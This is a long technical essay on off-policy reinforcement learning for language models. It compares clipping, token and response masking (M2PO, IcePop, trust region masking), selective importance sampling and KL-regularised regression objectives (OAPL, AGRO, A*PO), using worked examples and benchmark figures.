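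Clipping doesn't pull a model back towards the old policy. The objective is flat beyond the clipping limit, so if the limit is 1.2, a token whose probability ratio has reached 1.3 provides no gradient to bring it back. Updates from other tokens, which share the same weights, can then push the ratio to 2. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the clip as removing the incentive to move away from the old policy. A KL penalty, or a regression objective such as OAPL, does provide a gradient back towards the policy that generated the data.

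Even so, clipping did better than a penalty in the original experiments. Schulman and colleagues tested both on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best KL penalty scored 0.74, and training with neither scored −0.39. But the policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the data was never more than a few passes old.

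PPO doesn't clip the gradient when the advantage is negative and the ratio is high, so the update has no upper limit. This makes sense if the policy has really made a bad token more likely. But suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.9 because a rounding error sent it to a different expert. The ratio is 900, so a negative advantage produces an update 900 times the normal size. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* makes this objection, although its example swaps the two probabilities by mistake. In its experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, clipping led to a larger mismatch and a lower score than unclipped token ratios.

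### Training on data 256 updates old

The M2PO study by Zheng and colleagues tested whether clipping or the age of the data causes poor results when a model trains on stale data. In a "stale-k" run, the model trains on responses that it wrote about k updates earlier. Stale-256 data is between 256 and 259 updates old. No old enough version exists for the first 256 updates, so the original model writes those responses, using different training data each time. After that, the data improves as the model does, but the lag stays nearly constant, which makes its effect easier to isolate than in an ordinary asynchronous system.

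GRPO learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy as the lag increased. At stale-256, its average on eight maths benchmarks fell from 49.3% to 45.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 50.7% to 40.1% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

Without clipping, training on the same stale data sometimes matched training on fresh data before collapsing. So the old responses contained enough information to learn from, and clipped GRPO had failed to use it.

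The likely reason is that clipping fell mostly on tokens where the model's probability was spread over many options, as the study's analysis of 90 million tokens showed. GRPO often clipped words such as "First", "Thus", "simplify" and "verify", which tend to begin or connect steps in a solution.

Part of this pattern arises because a probability can't exceed 1. A token that the sampler gave a probability of 0.95 can reach a ratio of only 1.05, while one that it gave 0.20 can reach 5. An upper limit of 1.2 therefore never affects a token whose original probability was above 0.83. The correlation alone doesn't prove that losing uncertain tokens slowed learning, but the early gains without clipping also suggest that it did.

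### M2PO: a limit on the batch average

M2PO replaces the limit on each token with a limit on the batch, using the second moment of the log-ratio. It works as follows:

1. Select the tokens that the update would push further from the sampler, which are those with a positive advantage and a ratio above 1, or a negative advantage and a ratio below 1.
2. Average their squared log-ratios.
3. If the average exceeds 0.04, mask the token with the largest squared log-ratio and compute the average again. Repeat until it is no higher than 0.04.

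All the other tokens contribute ρA to the objective without clipping. The threshold is 0.2², so the average reaches it if every selected token has a log-ratio of 0.2, or a ratio of about 1.22.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens, all with positive advantages. Of these, 990 have a log-ratio of 0.05 and ten have a log-ratio of 0.5. The mean square is

(990 × 0.0025 + 10 × 0.25) / 1,000 ≈ 0.005,

so M2PO keeps every token. The ten outliers have a ratio of 1.65, and clipping at 0.2 would drop them all. If their advantages were negative, neither method would remove them.

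If the ten outliers instead have a log-ratio of 3, or a ratio of about 20, the mean square rises to 0.092. M2PO then masks outliers one at a time until four remain and the mean square falls to 0.039. Those four keep their ratio of 20 and account for about 7% of the total weight in the batch. M2PO doesn't limit any single token's ratio, and whether it masks a token depends on the rest of the batch. It introduces less bias than clipping because it removes far fewer tokens, but the tokens it removes are still likely to be uncertain ones.

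The researchers used the same threshold for six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on the eight benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, stale-256 | GSPO, stale-256 | M2PO, stale-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2% | 22.5% | 22.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 43.2% | 51.3% |
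| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 44.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | – | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | – | 52.6% |

M2PO's largest gain over a baseline was 11.2 points, against GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model. On the 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO removed 1.22% of tokens and M2PO removed 0.06%, close to the 0.05% that GRPO removed on fresh data. Several other methods, including CISPO and AReaL's decoupled PPO, became unstable early at stale-256 on the Llama model. GSPO stayed stable but lost accuracy.

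M2PO beat fresh-data GRPO on five of the six models, but the comparison changes the algorithm as well as the lag, so it doesn't show that old data is better. GRPO's "fresh" data was also up to three updates old, and GRPO still clipped it. With M2PO, the 7-billion-parameter model reached nearly the same final accuracy at lags of 0, 32, 64, 128 and 256. However, the study reports each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its score on the same benchmarks, which would hide a late decline. Lei and colleagues' later comparison still supports the main result, since M2PO lost less than two points there between the freshest and oldest data.

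### IcePop: removing tokens on both sides

M2PO and PPO both use the sign of the advantage to decide which tokens to remove. If the gap comes from rounding or from a different choice of expert, its direction has nothing to do with learning, so it may be safer to remove extreme tokens on both sides. IcePop, described in *Every Step Evolves* (2025), does this. The Ling Team developed it for Ring-1T, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters.

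IcePop uses only the mismatch part of the ratio, k = π_old/μ, in which the trainer and the sampler have the same weights. It multiplies a token's update by k if k is between 0.5 and 5, and by zero otherwise. PPO's clip still limits how far the policy moves during the updates. The Ring-1T report proves that, under certain conditions, the mismatch grows by at least a constant factor at each step, which fits Marek and Ryabinin's account of a self-reinforcing distortion.

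Other developers of large models have adopted two-sided masks. *GLM-5* (2026) adds IcePop to GRPO for its reasoning training. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) calls two-sided masking critical because mismatch could crash a run after several days. Its developers masked tokens with excessive ratios instead of capping the ratios, to avoid noisy updates. They also dropped a whole rollout if any token's ratio fell below 0.00001.

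Masking can bring back more drift than capping does. Consider one position where the two programs disagree badly:

| Token | Sampler | Trainer | Ratio | IcePop's weight | Weight with a cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.12 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

If every token gets a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, and exact weights give an average update of zero. IcePop updates the model only when the sampler picks A, so on average it raises A's logit by 0.12 and lowers B's by 0.10. With the cap, the logits change by only about 0.02. Advantages that average close to zero reduce this drift, and positions like this are rare, but the bias favours the token that is already likely under both programs.

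*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* explains why fixed limits fall mainly on uncertain tokens. Let p be the trainer's probability for a token, and let D be the trainer's odds, p/(1 − p), divided by the sampler's. Then

k = p + (1 − p) · D.

With D = 8, the ratio is 1.07 for a token at p = 0.99 and 7.3 for one at p = 0.10. IcePop keeps the first and drops the second, although the programs' odds differ by the same factor for both. In a mixture-of-experts model, the measured spread of log D changed by less than a factor of two between the most and least certain tokens. The paper therefore proposes *calibrated importance sampling*, which limits D instead of k. This caps the ratio at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), or about 1.02 for the first token and 3.1 for the second.

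The experiments trained three mixture-of-experts models on school maths, with three runs per method. These are the average accuracies on five maths benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Token ratios capped at 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Mask on the whole-response ratio | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
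| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

IcePop clearly helped the first model, but its gains on the other two were less than a point, about the size of the variation between runs. Calibrated sampling beat IcePop by less than a point on every model. A separate test on the first model gives stronger evidence that the choice of tokens matters. A fixed cap of 1.13 affected about as many tokens as the calibrated cap (4.3% against 3.8%), but average accuracy fell to 8.9%. Tokens with ratios below 1 contributed only 0.04% of the variance of the ratios, so IcePop's lower limit can do little to reduce noise in the weights.

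### Removing whole responses

A token mask leaves the rest of the response in the batch, even if the current policy would rarely reach that text. *Trust Region Masking* therefore removes the whole response if the KL divergence between the two policies exceeds a limit at any position. It calculates the divergence from the probabilities of every possible next token, so the result doesn't depend on which one the sampler picked.

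The paper guarantees that training on the objective that remains after masking improves the policy, but the guarantee is weak in practice. In its example, with 4,096 tokens and a limit of 0.0001, the bound on the error falls from 1,677 to 4.1. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so an update is guaranteed to help only if its predicted gain exceeds 4.1, more than four times the largest gain possible. The experiments used a limit of 0.05, 500 times looser. The guarantee also requires every text the model could reach to satisfy the limit, and in that case, as the paper acknowledges, the mask removes nothing. The paper recommends using the share of accepted responses as a diagnostic and keeping it above 70%.

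Masking whole responses favours short ones. If one token in 10,000 breaks the limit, the mask accepts about 90% of 1,000-token responses, 37% of 10,000-token responses and 4% of 32,000-token responses. Training therefore uses fewer of the model's long solutions, whether or not they are good. The paper proposes variants that adjust for length. The bias can be large even when few responses are rejected, because those responses may have very large ratios and would have contributed a lot to the correct gradient.

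In tests on competition maths with Qwen3-8B-Base, training stayed stable with a limit of either 0.05 on the largest divergence or 0.001 on the average divergence. When these limits were doubled, neither was enough alone, but using both kept training stable. This makes sense because the maximum detects isolated outliers and the average detects many small shifts.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses a narrower rule, removing a response only if its advantage is negative and the average of log(μ/π) over its tokens exceeds a limit. It takes μ directly from the sampler, so the average includes both staleness and numerical mismatch. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while mistakes it would no longer make can mislead or destabilise it.

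Averaging over tokens removes most of the bias against long responses. It also lets positive and negative log-ratios cancel and makes the rule insensitive to isolated outliers. In a 10,000-token response, a token whose probability has fallen by a factor of 900 raises the average by only 0.0007.

DeepSeek's rule has a different bias, because it removes only failures. If a prompt has eight responses, four correct with advantages of 0.5 and four wrong with advantages of −0.5, masking two of the wrong ones raises the average advantage from zero to 0.125, counting the masked responses as zero. The update then slightly favours imitating the sampler. This is usually less dangerous than further reducing the probability of responses that are already unlikely under the current model. DeepSeek found that the mask stabilised some otherwise unstable training scenarios, but this observation was qualitative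 and came from a system that also replayed expert routes.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a middle course with a running budget. Each token may diverge by up to a fixed amount, but this limit tightens if the total divergence of the earlier tokens exceeds their allowance. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and each token adds 0.02 to the allowance. After ten tokens, the budget is 0.1 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.3, and a response whose tokens each diverged by 0.03 has used all of it. The method then masks the next token if training on it would move the policy any further from the sampler. Early tokens count more than later ones because they affect more of the response.

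### Accepting some old tokens as if they were new

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses a random test instead of a fixed limit. Its method, *selective importance sampling*, is based on a classical way to turn samples from one distribution into samples from another. At each position, let M be the largest ratio π/μ over all possible tokens. The method accepts the sampled token, whose ratio is ρ, with probability ρ/M, so the accepted tokens follow the current policy's distribution exactly. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep their ordinary ratio, which the base algorithm may still clip.

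For example, with three possible tokens, M is 1.2:

| Token | Sampler | Current policy | Ratio | Chance of acceptance | Total weight after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 100% | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 83% | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 42% | 0.14 |

Accepted tokens make up 0.50, 0.25 and 0.083 of the samples, in the correct proportions of 6 : 3 : 1. Li and colleagues conclude that giving them a weight of 1 adds no bias, which is true of the accepted tokens alone. But the update also includes the rejected tokens, and the ordinary ratio doesn't correct them because they are no longer a fair sample from μ. Together, the two groups give A a weight of 0.50 instead of 0.60 and C 0.14 instead of 0.10.

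A token's total weight is π · (1 + (1 − ρ)/M). For the token with the largest ratio, which needs the most correction, this weight equals μ, so the method makes no correction there. It works much like a smooth cap, reducing noise but adding a bias towards the sampler.

The method also protects accepted tokens from clipping, because their ratio is now 1. This may explain much of the benefit. With an 8-billion-parameter model, adding the test raised GRPO's average on four maths benchmarks from 49.1% to 52.6%. But CISPO, which keeps every token and caps its weight, reached 54.4% without the test. The best result, 55.1%, came from adding the test to DAPO, a version of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit.

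To save time, the method searches for M only among the sampler's most likely tokens, typically 10 to 50 of them, and the whole procedure added about 1% to the running time. With 16 updates per batch, it accepted at least 80% of tokens on maths. It raised the final average by 3.3 points for GRPO, 4.1 for DAPO and 1.2 for GSPO. But the data in these runs was at most 15 updates old, so they provide little evidence about how it performs at lags as long as M2PO's.

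### Beyond mathematics

The M2PO and *Trust Region Masking* experiments covered only maths, and responses in the M2PO runs were at most 16,000 tokens long. IcePop has been used more broadly in practice. Ring-1T's reasoning stage applied it to maths, code, science and logic, with responses of up to 65,536 tokens, although the later stage for general tasks used ordinary GRPO.

Li and colleagues tested their method in controlled experiments on agents that answer questions with a search engine. It raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 3.1 points across three algorithms and two model sizes. It accepted fewer tokens than it did on maths problems, which they attribute to the larger shift between policies when reasoning alternates with tool calls. But each response had at most 4,096 tokens, far fewer than a long programming task needs.

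DeepSeek used its mask in a single training stage that combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. This is the most relevant evidence for long agent tasks, but it doesn't show how much the mask contributed or whether another rule would have done better.

The choice of rule probably matters more for long agent episodes. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the limit, a mask based on the largest divergence would keep fewer than one in 20,000 episodes of 100,000 tokens. A mask based on the average divergence would avoid this but could miss a single wrong tool call that determined everything after it.

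## Regression objectives that keep the model close to the data's source

A regression objective can use old data without importance ratios, clipping or masks. It is derived from the KL-regularised objective, whose best policy has a known formula. The formula gives a target probability for any response, whichever policy generated it, so training can fit the model's log-probabilities to these targets on old responses as well as new ones.

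### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the regularised objective is

J_β(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

To find its maximum, define

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) and π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the *partition function*, the sum that makes the probabilities π*(y) add up to one. Taking the logarithm of π* gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective leaves

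J_β(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, and its score is V* = β log Z, the *optimal value* of the prompt.

In the three-answer example, the answers A, B and C earn 1, 0.6 and 0, and make up 5%, 90% and 5% of a fixed dataset. If the reference policy has the same proportions, the optimum depends on β as follows:

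| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 89.8% | 2.7% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 75.2% | 24.8% | 0.003% | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 99.4% | 0.6% | practically 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Uncorrected training on this dataset stopped improving with A at 8.5%. A method that reaches π* can do much better with the same responses if β is small enough.

### One equation that holds for every response

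Rearranging the formula for π* gives

r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = V*.

The left side is the *regularised return*, which is the reward minus a penalty for making the response more likely than it was under the reference policy. At the optimum, it is the same for every response to a prompt, because the policy has raised the probability of better responses until the penalty cancels their extra reward.

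The sampling policy μ doesn't appear in this equation. Unlike the policy gradient, which is an average over responses from π, the equation holds for each response separately, so it doesn't matter how often the data contains that response or which model wrote it. A developer can therefore train on old data with the squared loss

average over the data of [β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − (r(y) − V*)]².

The loss is zero at π*. If the data includes every possible response, no other policy has zero loss. Changing the proportions of the data changes how much each error counts, but not which policy has zero loss. With a fixed reference model, the loss doesn't require μ's probabilities, so it also works for text written by people.

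Following the gradient of this loss moves the weights in the direction

(r(y) − V* − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))) · ∇log π(y).

This looks like REINFORCE with V* as the baseline and a third term that grows as the response's probability moves away from its value under the reference. The bracket is zero when the response reaches its target probability. Past the target, the bracket changes sign and the update moves the probability back toward the target, which PPO's clip can't do.

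The probability ratio appears only inside a logarithm, which limits the noise. The 5,000-token response with an importance weight of 148 contributes only β log 148, or 5.0β.

### OAPL's estimate from eight responses

The difficulty is that V* depends on Z, a sum over all possible responses. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, avoid it by using the sampling policy itself as the reference. Z is then the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the sampler, and a group of G such responses gives the estimate

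V̂ = β log[(1/G) Σ exp(rᵢ/β)].

Suppose the sampler writes eight responses to a problem, two of them correct, and β is 1. Then V̂ = log((2e + 6)/8) = 0.357. Each response's target ratio π/μ is exp((r − V̂)/β):

| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minus V̂ | 0.643 | −0.357 |
| Target ratio | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Regularised return at the target | 1 − log 1.90 = 0.357 | 0 − log 0.70 = 0.357 |

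The regularised return is 0.357 for both, as the equation requires. The target ratios average (2 × 1.90 + 6 × 0.70)/8 = 1, so the probabilities still sum to 1. If a quarter of the sampler's responses are correct, 47.5% of the new policy's responses are correct.

With β = 0.1, V̂ rises to 0.861 and the target ratio of a correct response becomes 4. The ratio can't go higher, because 4 × 25% is already 100%. The target ratio of a wrong response falls to about 0.0002.

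A smaller β also makes the value harder to estimate. If 5% of responses are correct, two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct response, and V̂ is then zero. This is close to the true value of 0.08 at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the true value is 0.70.

The full algorithm, *optimal advantage-based policy optimization with lagged inference policy* (OAPL), works like this:

1. Copy the trainer's weights to the sampler.
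2. Let the sampler write groups of responses into a buffer while the trainer minimises the squared loss on them.
3. After L updates, copy the weights again and empty the buffer.

Emptying the buffer ensures that each value estimate uses responses from a single policy. The loss uses the μ(y) that the sampler recorded, so it has no importance weights, clipping or separate π_old.

Using the sampler as the reference can cause drift when the sampler's arithmetic differs from the trainer's. If all eight responses earn the same reward, V̂ equals that reward and every target ratio is 1. The loss then trains the model to imitate the sampler, including its rounding errors. Marek and Ryabinin warn about this drift. Infrequent copying gives the errors fewer chances to accumulate, but the OAPL experiments don't measure this effect separately.

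### Two ways to keep the optimum in place

How much freedom does a developer have in designing such an update? Cao and colleagues study the class

average over μ of ω(y) · A(y) · ∇log π(y),

where ω(y) is any weight for the whole response and A(y) is its reward minus a baseline that depends only on the prompt. The reward may include the KL penalty. They ask when the optimal policy is *stationary*, meaning that the average update is zero once the model has reached it. Otherwise, training would push even a perfect model away from the optimum.

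Their theorem implies that either the weights at the optimum are proportional to the full importance ratio, π*(y)/μ(y), or the update includes KL regularisation and its baseline equals V*. Without the KL penalty, the weights must be proportional to this ratio for every response whose reward differs from the baseline.

Without a penalty, the best policy never produces the worse responses in the data. Their advantages are usually nonzero, so the update has to give them zero weight, which the importance ratio does because π*(y) is zero for them. With the penalty, every response has a regularised return of V* at the optimum. Subtracting V* makes every advantage zero, so the average update is zero whatever the proportions of responses in the data.

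Before the policy reaches the optimum, the second route's update can point in a different direction from the on-policy gradient.

An update that fails the test can still succeed on particular data. In the three-answer example, subtracting the mean reward worked until the data changed to 2% A and 93% B. With the regression objective, using the sampler as the reference and β = 0.1, the same change only lowers A's optimal share from 75% to 54%.

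### Minimising a variance instead of estimating the value

A developer can also avoid estimating V*. If the regularised return is the same for every response at the optimum, its variance there is zero. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, use this variance as the loss. Write R(y) for the regularised return under the current policy and R̄ for its average over the data. Since only the log-probability in R depends on the weights, ∇R = −β∇log π, and

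∇ Var(R) = −2β · average over μ of (R(y) − R̄) · ∇log π(y).

Minimising the variance is therefore the same as following a group-relative policy gradient, with the KL penalty included in each response's reward before the group mean is subtracted. Cao and colleagues analyse this equivalence and connect it to an older family of algorithms that learn values instead of policies. The group mean satisfies the condition in their theorem because, at the optimum, every return equals V*, and so does the mean.

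Tang and colleagues prove that π* is the only policy that minimises the variance, as long as the sampler can produce every response the reference policy can. Their algorithm, *any-generation reward optimization* (AGRO), compares each response with the mean of the others in its group. In the eight-response example, the variance starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19 and falls to zero when the ratios reach 1.90 and 0.70.

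The KL penalty has to be included in the return. A common alternative subtracts the mean from the raw rewards and adds the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) as a separate term. The two versions have the same average gradient on-policy, but in a small simulation with responses sampled from the reference policy, AGRO converged to π* and the version with the separate term didn't.

The evidence from language models is modest. Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the MATH dataset, with rewards of 1 and 0 and four responses per prompt. When all the responses came from the starting model, AGRO reached a higher peak accuracy than the regularised policy gradient and stayed ahead when the two were compared after the same number of passes through the data. Without regularisation, accuracy crashed as training continued. But when the researchers replaced on-policy samples with older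 ones half the time, AGRO and the regularised policy gradient did about equally well. They caution that learning can still become unstable when the data is extremely off-policy, and suggest combining AGRO with importance sampling.

### Missing responses and random tools

The loss compares only responses in the data, so the guarantee requires good coverage. In the maths problem, the 100 old responses give the answers 12 and 15 but never the correct 18, so the variance depends only on the relative probabilities of 12 and 15. It is zero whenever those two are in the right proportion, even if they share 1% of the probability and the model gives the other 99% to 18, or to 21, which is also missing from the data.

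Cao and colleagues give a bound that makes the requirement precise. If π̂ is the policy with the lowest variance on data from n prompts, then with probability at least 1 − ζ,

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ constant × (H + B) × √((1 + C) · log(N/ζ) / n).

Here H is the largest possible total reward, B is the largest size of β log(π/π_ref) for any candidate policy, and N is the number of candidates. C measures coverage as the largest chi-square divergence between the data and any candidate, summed over all positions. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the bound. But because C depends on every candidate, the bound is useful only when the data covers all of them (all-policy coverage). A small shift in the baseline relaxes this requirement.

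An explicit value estimate gives some protection, which the variance lacks, against moving probability to unseen answers. In OAPL's example, the target ratios average exactly 1 over the group. If the model moved 90% of its probability to unseen answers, the ratios for all eight responses would fall below their targets, and the loss would rise.

The equation also assumes *deterministic transitions*, which means the same action in the same situation always leads to the same next situation. Writing a token satisfies this, as does calling a calculator or searching a fixed collection of documents. Searching the live web or calling a tool that sometimes times out violates it, because the return then depends partly on chance and no policy can make it equal for every episode.

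Suppose an agent calls a tool that returns a useful result half the time. After a useful result, the agent chooses between method P, which gives a reward of 1, and method Q, which gives 0.8. After a useless result, the reward is 0. The sampler and the reference policy pick P half the time, and β is 0.1. The optimal agent picks P 88% of the time, and its regularised return is then 0.943 after a useful result and 0 after a useless one. Subtracting the mean return of 0.472 gives every episode with a useful result an advantage of 0.472, whichever method the agent chose. The update therefore reinforces whichever method the sampler picked, even though the advantage came from the tool's result. For the optimal agent, the average update to P's logit should be zero, but it is 0.5 × 0.472 × (0.50 − 0.88) = −0.09, which pulls the agent back towards choosing the methods equally often.

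The error disappears if the sampler already behaves like the optimal policy after the tool call, and it grows as chance plays a larger role. Developers have still used such losses for agents. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K2 and KARL, a method for training knowledge agents, as examples. These examples show that the losses are usable for agents, but not how much the randomness reduces performance.

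### Four choices of baseline and reference

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, by Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), introduced the loss that OAPL builds on. Their algorithm, A*PO, estimates the optimal value from the starting model's responses and keeps that model as the reference throughout. Because the value doesn't depend on the current policy, training needs only one response per prompt, which saves time and memory. A*PO matched or beat other methods on reasoning benchmarks and stayed closer to the starting model. Ritter and colleagues point out that A*PO was on-policy, so those results give little evidence about training on stale data.

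Moonshot AI trained its large model Kimi K2 with a similar loss that uses the mean reward as the baseline, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues describe.

| Method | Reference policy | Baseline | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A*PO | starting model, fixed | optimal value, from the starting model's responses | current policy |
| AGRO | starting model, fixed | mean regularised return | any policy with enough coverage |
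| Kimi K2 | the policy that sampled the batch | mean reward | the same policy |
| OAPL | the lagged sampler | optimal value, from the group | the same sampler |

A single identity explains the effect of the baseline. For any baseline b, the average squared error is the variance plus the square of the average error:

loss = Var(R) + (R̄ − b)².

AGRO sets b to R̄, so the second term is always zero. When the sampler is the reference, R̄ equals the mean reward plus β · KL(μ ‖ π). Kimi K2's second term is therefore β² · KL(μ ‖ π)², an extra penalty for moving away from the sampler. OAPL's second term is zero at the optimum and grows if the policy moves too little or too far.

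Kimi K2's baseline doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem by Cao and colleagues, and the minimum of its loss differs slightly from π*. In the eight-response example, the share of correct responses would settle at 45.2% instead of 47.5% with β = 1, and at 94.5% instead of nearly 100% with β = 0.1. The bias makes each round of training change the model less, and later rounds can make up the difference.

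Huang, Jiang and colleagues calculate that, in theory, the mean-reward version needs a number of updates that grows like 1/ε^3.5 to get within ε of the best reward, because it has to regularise more strongly to keep the bias small. With the optimal value as the baseline, the number of updates grows like 1/ε³. But estimating that value accurately takes more responses per prompt, so the total number of samples grows like 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε^3.5. Which baseline is more efficient depends on whether sampling or training is the bottleneck.

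### How OAPL performed with old data

Ritter and colleagues first tested OAPL on competition maths with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. They copied the weights to the sampler every 50 updates. They compared OAPL with a GRPO run whose data was at most one update old and which used importance ratios to correct for numerical mismatch. Both runs used eight responses per prompt, with up to 16,384 tokens each.

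Over three runs, OAPL beat GRPO on all three benchmarks, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts at each problem. Entropy collapsed during training with GRPO but not with OAPL. This probably explains why OAPL still did better on average with up to 256 attempts, since a model that keeps trying different approaches has more chances to find one that works. Copying the weights only every 100 updates also gave stable training.

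The reported accuracies are averages of each run's best result on the benchmarks, which inflates the scores of any method whose results fluctuate. The researchers tried four combinations of OAPL's settings and reported the best, but they describe no similar search for GRPO. They also didn't compare OAPL with M2PO or other methods designed for stale data. The experiment shows that OAPL can learn well from data dozens of updates old, but it doesn't show that OAPL is the best method for such data.

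The code experiment used much older data. Ritter and colleagues set out to match DeepCoder, a public coding model trained with a modified GRPO, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

1. The starting model wrote eight responses to every prompt in DeepCoder's training set. The researchers dropped prompts with no correct response.
2. OAPL trained on the rest for one pass, about 400 updates, without refreshing the sampler.
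3. The resulting model wrote new responses to 4,000 prompts, and OAPL trained on those for four passes.

On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the model trained with OAPL matched or slightly beat DeepCoder at every number of attempts tested. OAPL used about 200,000 training responses and DeepCoder about 650,000. DeepCoder capped its early responses at half the length it allowed later. If each early response counts as half, DeepCoder's total falls to about 580,000, which is still nearly three times OAPL's.

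The lag in the first stage rose gradually from zero to about 400, so it averaged about 200. The lag in M2PO's runs stayed near 256 throughout, which makes the headline figures hard to compare.

Two details weaken the comparison with DeepCoder. Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce its published score of 60.6%, so they compared OAPL with the lower score they measured. They also tested four checkpoints of their own model on the benchmark and reported the best. The saving in samples is too large for a small selection effect to explain, but OAPL's slight lead in score may not be.

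### Two values of β

The theory also assumes a single β, but the experiments use 1 in the value estimate and 0.001 in the squared loss. In the eight-response example, V̂ is still 0.357, but the target log-ratios become 0.643/0.001 = 643 for correct responses and −357 for wrong ones. No policy can reach these targets, because the probabilities of the correct responses would add up to far more than 100%. The proof that the loss is zero at the optimum therefore doesn't apply to these settings.

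The small value makes more sense for a long response, because the log-ratio adds up the changes at every token and the penalty therefore grows with length. Tang and colleagues recommend a β of roughly one divided by the number of tokens for this reason. In a 10,000-token response, a log-ratio of 643 averages only 0.064 per token.

Using 0.001 in both places would cause another problem. V̂ would be 0.9986, so a correct response would have an advantage of 0.0014 and a wrong one −0.9986. The model would learn almost entirely by making wrong responses less likely. Using 1 in the estimate instead gives advantages of 0.643 and −0.357, fairly close to the 0.75 and −0.25 from subtracting the mean reward.

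In practice, OAPL behaves much like REINFORCE with a slightly raised baseline and a weak pull towards the sampler. When a correct response's log-ratio reaches 100, the pull has reduced its update only from 0.643 to 0.543. The experiments don't show how much of the stability comes from this pull rather than from the baseline or from keeping the sampler unchanged for many updates.

### A fixed or a moving anchor

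A fixed reference limits how far the model can ever move from its starting point. OAPL and Kimi K2 move the reference, so each round limits only the distance from the latest sampler. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after n rounds is

πₙ(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(n · r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model. Ten rounds at β = 1 have the same result as one round at β = 0.1. In the three-answer example, A's probability is 7.4% after one round, 75% after ten and 99.4% after twenty. A moving reference therefore allows small, easy steps without limiting the final result.

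Huang, Jiang and colleagues argue that the steps matter even with fresh data. They prove that REINFORCE can suffer *coverage collapse*, in which the probability of the best response becomes tiny while the expected reward keeps rising. Suppose the current policy gives 5% probability to an answer with reward 1, 65% to one with reward 0.9 and 30% to one with reward 0. The on-policy update raises the best answer's logit by 0.018 times the learning rate and the second-best answer's by 0.172 times the learning rate. The best answer's probability falls because its logit rises by less than the probability-weighted average, which is 0.056 times the learning rate. Its next update is then smaller, because the update is proportional to that probability.

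In their worst case, the starting model gives the best response a probability of at least one in six, yet training takes exponentially many updates to get close to the best reward. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't help, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy resists the collapse only after most of the damage is done.

With a moving reference, the penalty can be strong in every round. The target ratio of the best response is exp((r − V*)/β). Unless all rewards are equal, V* is below the highest reward, so this ratio is above 1. The best responses therefore remain available to learn from if each round comes close enough to its target. For a simplified model with fixed features, Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that the number of updates grows only polynomially as the required accuracy increases. The result covers Kimi K2's loss and a version of PPO with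 a moving reference.

The proofs treat a whole response as a single action and require each round to reach its target fairly accurately, but many real runs make only one to four updates per round. Practical experience still supports their conclusion. ProRL, a 2025 project on long training runs, found that the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference could dominate the loss and slow learning, so it reset the reference periodically.

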